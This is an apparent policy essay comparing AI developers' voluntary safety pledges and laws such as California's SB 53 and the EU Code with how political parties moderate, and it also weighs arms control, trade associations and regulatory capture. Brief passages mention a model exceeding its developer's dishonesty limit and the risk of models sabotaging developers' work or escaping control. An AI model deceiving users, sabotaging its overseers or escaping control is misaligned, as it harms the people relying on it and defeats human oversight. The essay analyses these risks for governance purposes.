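In August 2025, xAI set itself a limit on dishonesty, and a week later it released a model that exceeded the limit. Under SB 53, the attorney general could treat such a release as a violation after January 2026. In an early dispute under the law, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The two sides still disagreed about what the framework meant, but a court could now settle the question instead of the company.

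However, the developer rather than the state decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can lower its standards as long as it explains the change. This rewards companies for promising little. If one developer promises ten safety tests for each model and another promises five, and both carry out nine, only the first has broken the law.

Anthropic keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its voluntary safety policy. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work or escape control. Anthropic kept its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which it said would describe good practice even where that differed from the law or went beyond it.

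If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it has not broken the California rule that it must follow its framework, though a misleading public statement about the promise could still get it into legal trouble. This arrangement makes sense legally, and it may leave the company freer to set ambitious goals, since missing one will not lead to a fine. But a reader who wants to know what Anthropic must do, rather than what it intends to do, has to look at the framework, which is the thinner document.

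The size of the penalty is another weakness. The table compares the three arrangements for an imaginary developer with revenue of $20 billion a year.

| Arrangement | Who writes the detailed rules | Who can punish a breach | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each company, with standards to follow from joint meetings | Nobody under the Accord itself; possibly the FTC for deception | None specified |
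| SB 53 | Each company, within a list of required subjects | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| EU Code and AI Act | Independent experts drafted the Code; each company writes its framework under it | The European Commission, for breaches of the Act | $600 million |

The developer earns $1 million in about 26 minutes and $600 million in about 11 days. In the two-firm example, skipping the tests brought an extra $4 billion when the other firm tested, so neither fine would have changed the decision. The $4 billion is invented, but a lead over a competitor could easily be worth more than $1 million. If SB 53 restrains large developers, it will be mainly because lawsuits bring publicity and force them to produce internal documents. The Commission's strongest power is probably that it can take a model off the market, which could cost the developer far more than the fine.

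Other states have taken somewhat different approaches, as Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explained in November 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which resembles SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. The Illinois audits could do the most to close the gap in SB 53, because someone other than the developer would check each year whether the developer follows its framework. Crowell & Moring reported that California has also passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors.

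### Do pledges delay laws?

Some critics think voluntary commitments are worse than useless because they take away the pressure for legislation. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos suggested that Amodei's proposals could be an effort to head off government regulation just as public pressure for it was growing. She also argued that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones to judge its risks. Senator Elizabeth Warren responded to the Accord by calling self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*.

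A pledge could delay a law without anyone intending it to. After an accident, voters want legislators to act. If companies promise to deal with the problem themselves, legislators can wait to see whether they do. By the time the promise fails, voters may have turned to other issues.

Several politicians have placed responsibility on the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress needed more time and that AI companies bore responsibility, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to go ahead and regulate themselves. On the day of the signing, Johnson appeared with the executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, Roll Call reported in *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

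On the same day, 29 September, a Republican blocked an AI safety bill in the Senate. Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, had asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The Senate then left Washington, and Warner did not expect it back until after the November elections.

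There is little reason to think the Accord stopped the bill, despite the timing. Everett and Gold (2026) had reported that morning, before the signing, that negotiations between the parties were stuck, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Two weeks earlier, before there was an Accord, Senator John Kennedy had tried the same fast procedure for a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. His fellow Republican Rand Paul objected that the requirement might reach as far as software for checking prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

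Cruz also backed a rival bill. The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, a mid-September Reuters interview with Warner, names Cruz among the supporters of a bipartisan safety bill. Warner had declined to back it as a first step because much of it concerned reporting incidents after they happened. Cruz may therefore have objected because he preferred his own approach.

The companies' requests for regulation complicate the argument further. In mid-September the heads of leading AI companies were asking for more government oversight while Trump and Republican leaders in Congress resisted, according to Business Standard's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Asking for rules in general is easy, and developers have opposed particular bills before, but in this case the government did not need the companies to persuade it not to legislate. The government's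 reluctance probably explains both the lack of a law and the choice of a voluntary agreement.

The Accord could still delay legislation. The clearest evidence would be a legislator who supported a bill and then dropped it, citing the Accord. A more likely effect, though harder to detect, is that undecided members of Congress wait for the January deadlines to pass and then for the first audits.

### Pledges as drafts of laws

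Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that these are a trial run for legislation. Holden Karnofsky argued this in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), more than a year before he led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy. In his view, companies that try out if-then rules like Anthropic's learn which ones are workable and build agreement on them, and regulators can then enforce them. He added that people can agree on such a rule even if they disagree about how soon the danger will arrive.

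The record since then supports him fairly well. Anthropic published the first framework in 2023, sixteen companies promised at Seoul in 2024 to write their own, and in 2025 both California and the European Code required one. Voluntary commitments also had some influence on federal policy. The Biden administration followed the 2023 commitments with an executive order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests, but Trump rescinded it soon after he returned to office.

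By June 2026 OpenAI wanted Congress to build on state laws, including a relatively strong one in Illinois that Anthropic also supported, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The Accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Demis Hassabis similarly proposed a testing body to which developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, with the tests becoming compulsory once they had proved reliable, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Standards Authority that three developers later planned has no compulsory stage.

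None of this shows that the pledges brought laws sooner. California might have legislated in 2025 without them, and perhaps more strictly, since its governor had vetoed a tougher bill the year before. Companies also have an interest in offering their existing documents as the model for a law, because they will then have to change little to comply. SB 53 made the frameworks compulsory but kept their main weakness by letting each developer choose its own thresholds.

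In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act, which would go further than any of the pledges. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess developers, which would answer Desai's question about who is qualified. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Congress had not passed the bill, or any competing bill, by late November.

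## Where does the comparison with political parties fail?

The Frontier Act would let an American official suspend a developer's work, a kind of power that governments have often already had over political parties. This is one of many differences between the two cases. No published study appears to have applied the inclusion-moderation hypothesis to AI developers or any other companies, so the comparison is an inference. Schwedler ended her review by urging scholars to look beyond Islamists, but she meant to other political actors. Studies of voluntary programmes examine a similar question about companies, but they don't test the mechanisms that party scholars proposed.

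### Customers and investors instead of voters

A political party can lose the votes of people it alarms, and an AI developer can lose customers in the same way. Customers do care about some kinds of safety. A firm that lets an AI agent work on its files, for example, wants the agent to follow instructions. But a model that would help a stranger make a pathogen may still serve its paying customers well. Most of the people it endangers are not customers, so they can't pressure the developer by taking their business elsewhere, whereas in an election people can vote against a party they would never have supported.

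Investors can replace managers or refuse to provide more money. They lose money if an accident leads to lawsuits but profit if the company releases a better model before its rivals. A pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies should in theory want more caution than a developer's founders, because an attack on the internet would damage its other holdings. It is too early to know whether such funds will press for caution, since Anthropic only recently sold shares to the public.

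AI developers compete for customers much as parties compete for votes, but this gives them a reason mainly to prevent harms that customers notice. It gives them much less reason to prevent harm to everyone else.

### Regulation and liability instead of repression

Fear of the state restrains a political party if the state can hurt the party and treats it better when it moderates. Regulators can hurt AI developers, but they do not always treat cautious ones better. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Other developers could conclude that restraint gets a company punished.

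Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, usually applies only after the harm occurs and often falls on someone other than the developer. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford notes that existing law already covers crimes committed with AI, citing a political consultant who used a clone of President Biden's voice. US regulators fined the consultant, not the company whose software produced the voice.

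Partial liability may not be enough to make a developer delay a risky release. Suppose, for illustration, that a month's delay would cost the developer $1 billion and remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The delay would spare society an expected loss of $5 billion. If courts would make the developer pay for only a tenth of the damage, the delay would save it an expected $0.5 billion, so it would release the model on time. Full liability would reverse the decision, but only if the developer had more than $100 billion to lose, since a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, the same as the cost of the delay.

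Governments can legitimately put much more pressure on AI developers than on political parties, because inspecting a dangerous product does not harm a democracy the way banning a peaceful party does.

### Staff instead of party officials and members

In Michels's account, the paid officials who ran a revolutionary party grew cautious because their jobs depended on its survival. A developer's safety staff also have careers tied to caution, and new laws give them permanent work writing frameworks and incident reports. But they don't run the company. OpenAI, for example, broke up its team working on the control of very advanced AI ten months after announcing it.

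The rest of a developer's organisation often works against moderation. Data centres and large research teams are expensive, and the company pays for them by selling better models or by persuading investors that it will. The need to maintain the organisation should still discourage risks that could destroy the company, but it does little to discourage risks that the company would survive.

Leaders of AI companies have to justify themselves to their employees, as party leaders do to members, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive stepped down, and he was back within days. Few party members have that much power. But the employees used it to reinstate Altman rather than to make the company more cautious, and many of them owned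 stakes in the company that would have lost value in a collapse.

In Schwedler's explanation, party members debate whether a new practice is acceptable and then accept the result of a vote. No frontier developer is known to let its staff decide safety policy by vote. Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy is perhaps the closest case. Holden Karnofsky argued for the change for about a year, and defended it by appealing to the company's purpose of making AI safer. A party would justify crossing a red line to its members in the same way, but here the argument led to a weaker pledge. Of the four mechanisms, justification to employees applies best to AI developers, as long as we accept that it can loosen norms as well as tighten them.

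### Entering the process and writing its rules

Jordan's Islamists gained a legal party and seats in parliament by accepting limits on their conduct. AI developers were already selling their products and advising officials when the White House invited them to make promises in 2023, so the government could not require them to change in exchange for a place in public life.

Governments can still withhold other things, such as contracts, licences or market access. An invitation to a summit also confers status, which matters to states in international institutions and may matter to executives. But status encourages good conduct only if those who behave badly risk losing it. xAI signed the White House Accord a year after it released a model that exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty.

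Developers also write many of the rules meant to constrain them, as parties do when members of parliament vote on election law. But a party's opponents vote on that law too and want the party to lose, whereas large developers often share an interest in lighter rules even though they compete.

Shutting companies out of the drafting would deprive regulators of technical knowledge they lack. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable for this reason. A government could take companies' advice and still leave the final decision to people they do not employ. This would preserve most of the benefit, though officials would need enough expertise to recognise bad advice.

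### Competition and rivals outside

Competition for votes helps moderate a political party, but competition among AI developers mostly rewards speed. An executive who comes to believe that the industry should slow down may still release the next model on schedule, because a rival would otherwise take the customers. If so, persuading executives will not change developers' conduct much.

This objection assumes a clear line between belief and interest, which Schwedler questioned in studies of parties. She cited the political scientist Timothy Mitchell's observation that what counts as rational always depends on context. Racing looks sensible to Anthropic's leaders partly because they believe that less careful rivals would take the lead and that safety research requires access to the most advanced models. An executive who faced the same rivals but doubted either claim might pause. A change of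 belief can therefore affect conduct, but a general concern about safety may be the wrong belief to change, because the belief that one company stopping alone makes the world more dangerous has more influence on what companies do.

Rivals can also undo a developer's restraint by releasing a similar model a few months after the developer withholds one. When an armed group gives up violence, by contrast, there is usually less violence even if other groups continue. Political parties have a milder version of the developers' problem, as when Israel's moderate religious nationalists lost ground to a more radical party.

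The effect of one company's restraint depends on the danger. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2 per cent chance in a year of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If one developer eliminates its own risk and the other four change nothing, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent, so its competitors have not cancelled the benefit of its restraint.

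Now suppose the danger is that criminals will obtain a model that can design a pathogen. If all five developers are about to release such a model and four hold back, the criminals will use the fifth developer's model. Restraint then only delays the danger, unless every developer holds back. The objection is much stronger for misuse of widely available models than for accidents inside a developer's own systems.

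### Speed and irreversible mistakes

Political parties usually moderate slowly, while AI models can gain dangerous abilities within months. The future leaders of Egypt's Wasat party took about two decades to start working with leftists. In Jordan the change took only a few years after the political opening of 1989, but Schwedler (2006), in *Does Inclusion Lead to Moderation?*, did not claim that the Islamic Action Front had become fully committed to liberal democratic norms. If a committee changes its members' views gradually, the models it was discussing may be obsolete by the time those views have changed.

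Companies can change faster than parties because a chief executive can order a new policy without winning over a congress of members. Beliefs can change quickly too. Wickham used Nancy Bermeo's definition of political learning, under which it results from severe crises, frustrations and dramatic changes in people's surroundings. Dario Amodei's move from transparency laws to a slowdown took about eight months and followed such a crisis. But an executive can reverse an order just as quickly, whereas a party that has spent years justifying a position to its members may find it harder to abandon.

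A society must also survive a crisis to learn from it. Asef Bayat, whose work Schwedler reviewed, described how Islamism in Iran changed through trial and error. Attempts to govern by Islamist principles exposed the weaknesses of those principles, and many former revolutionaries came to warn that a religious state endangered both religion and the state. The process caused great suffering, but Iranians could still learn from it. There might be no second attempt after a failure of AI control if it killed a large part of humanity or permanently removed humans from power.

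Scholars of Islamist parties faced a similar fear, that a party might win one election and abolish all later ones. In January 1992 Algeria's army cancelled an election that the Islamic Salvation Front was about to win, and the civil war that followed killed many tens of thousands of people. Excluding a party was therefore dangerous too. Instead of excluding a party or trusting it, a country can put safeguards in place before the party takes power, such as a constitutional court that can overrule it. For AI, the equivalent would be controls that take effect before a company trains or releases a dangerous model, whatever the company's leaders believe.

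The possibility of irreversible harm also changes what counts as success. A programme that persuades nine out of ten chemical companies to cut their pollution makes the air cleaner. For AI developers, average improvement is a poor measure of success, because one developer could cause a catastrophe even if the other nine act safely.

### The four conditions applied to AI

Including a party seemed to work best when it could be excluded for bad behaviour, was rewarded for moderating, debated openly and did not write its own rules. The table applies these conditions to the White House Accord and to the European Code together with the law that backs it.

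| Condition | White House Accord | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour averts exclusion | No threat of exclusion | The Commission can take a model off the market |
| Moderation earns a reward | Good publicity, and perhaps less pressure for a law | A simpler way to show compliance |
| Members debate openly | No such requirement | No binding debate among staff |
| Others write the rules | The companies work out standards together | Independent experts drafted the Code, but each company decides how much risk to accept |

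The European arrangement comes closer to meeting every condition except debate. A government can't easily require a company to debate its decisions internally, but it can protect employees who raise objections. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in October 2026, and whatever the real reason, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders.

These conditions came from a small number of political parties, so they are a rough guide to what might work for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026 when few of the conditions were in place. A frightening incident seems to have been enough to make them stop, at least for a few weeks.

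### Do officials come to think like developers?

Secular Turks became more accepting of Islamists while the Islamists were moderating. Officials and standards experts who work with AI developers may similarly adopt some of the developers' assumptions, for example that testing a model is the main way to make it safe, or that slowing down would let China take the lead. Developers could then appear more moderate because the people judging them had come to share some of their views.

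Harmful industry influence on government is usually called regulatory capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's intent and action, according to The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016). An official who honestly comes to agree with a company would fit this definition only if the company had set out to bring that about and the resulting policy harmed the public. Wei and colleagues use the term cultural capture for the effect of shared assumptions, social networks and admiration for high-status people in the industry, which can occur without bribery or deceit.

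AI is a likely setting for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) associates it with rapid innovation, companies that know more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. But the direct evidence on whether capture has happened is mixed.

In early 2024 Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts, none of whom then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. In 15 interviews the experts said companies influenced US policy by shaping its agenda, and in seven they mentioned cultural capture through status. Yet most did not think the industry had already captured US policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none, whereas George Stigler was concerned about strict rules that keep out new competitors. The counts show which channels the experts thought of, not how strong each one is. The interviews also took place before the second Trump administration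 and the White House Accord.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, examined news articles published around large international AI events. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, resembling methods used by the tobacco, drug and oil industries, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is good evidence that companies try to influence officials but weaker evidence that they succeed, because reporters can seldom see what changed an official's mind.

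In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. Comments from businesses cited less evidence than others of equal length, while those from universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies dominate regulators through public comments alone. Companies could still have influence in private meetings, which an analysis of public comments does not cover.

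An agency may cite a company's comment without following its advice. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love argued that agencies acknowledge comments partly to help their rules survive a court challenge.

Historians of regulation have sometimes been too quick to conclude that an industry had captured its regulator. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek the abolition of the new railway regulator, because it would increasingly take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have repeatedly quoted the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that it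 contains only a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and no evidence of what the regulator later did.

The same caution applies to California's SB 53 and the European Code, which resemble frameworks that developers had already written. Legislators may have adopted the companies' view of good practice. But METR, a non-profit, helped develop the idea of such frameworks, and officials may have copied it because they had nothing better.

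Following the same officials over several years would provide better evidence. If officials who frequently met developers came to share the developers' views on testing or racing, while similar colleagues who rarely met them did not, contact would be a plausible cause. Researchers would need the officials' statements from before the meetings, since agencies may assign people who already like the industry to work with it.

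Another test, which Carpenter proposed in ProMarket, is to compare a policy with the purpose of the law behind it. If a law requires a regulator to prevent severe harm, and the regulator drops an effective safety test because developers find it expensive, that would suggest capture much more strongly than similar wording does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns of a related problem, that risk management may come to suit large developers and their technical experts without sufficiently reducing harm. Researchers could look for this by checking whether regulators' guidance covers harms that the companies' specialists do not usually study.

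### Arms control and trade associations

States negotiating arms limits face much the same problem that made developers weaken their pause pledges. Each side may prefer mutual restraint to a race, but fears being the only one to stop. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and joining it did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly running a huge weapons programme.

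Arms control can also change conduct without a large material reward. Alastair Iain Johnston argued that China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 partly out of concern for its international image, although the treaty limited its ability to improve its weapons. The same kind of social influence might work on a developer whose leaders want other laboratories to see them as responsible.

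In their everyday behaviour, AI companies resemble members of a trade association more than political parties. Members of a trade association sell competing products but share a reputation, and a programme such as Responsible Care can improve that reputation while reluctant members do little. Trade associations also lobby, which helps explain why companies may cooperate on safety standards while working together to resist a law.

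| | Political parties | States in arms control | Firms in trade associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to join | A legal chance of winning power | Limits on a rival's weapons | A better shared reputation and fewer new laws |
| Main obstacle to restraint | Committed supporters may leave | A rival may cheat and get ahead | Other members may benefit without doing the work |
| Most useful check | Institutions that can exclude the party | Inspections | Inspectors backed by a regulator |
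| AI conduct it explains best | Arguments inside a company over its principles | Pledges that depend on what rivals do | Similar frameworks and joint lobbying |

Arms control is a better comparison for pauses and limits on capability. It explains why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some safeguards depend on what their competitors do, and why Amodei wants outsiders to verify companies' conduct. The comparison with trade associations better explains commitments that place little burden on companies, including most of those made in 2023. The party comparison is still useful for explaining how people inside an organisation come to accept something they once ruled out, which the other two comparisons leave largely unexplained.

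Inspecting AI is in some ways harder than inspecting missiles. Missiles are large and inspectors can count them, while a developer can copy a model's weights and run them in another building. But every developer operates under a government that could send in inspectors and punish a breach, whereas no government can enforce a treaty on the United States and Russia. Congress could therefore largely solve the arms-control problem between American companies. Solving it between American and Chinese developers would still require an agreement between the two states.
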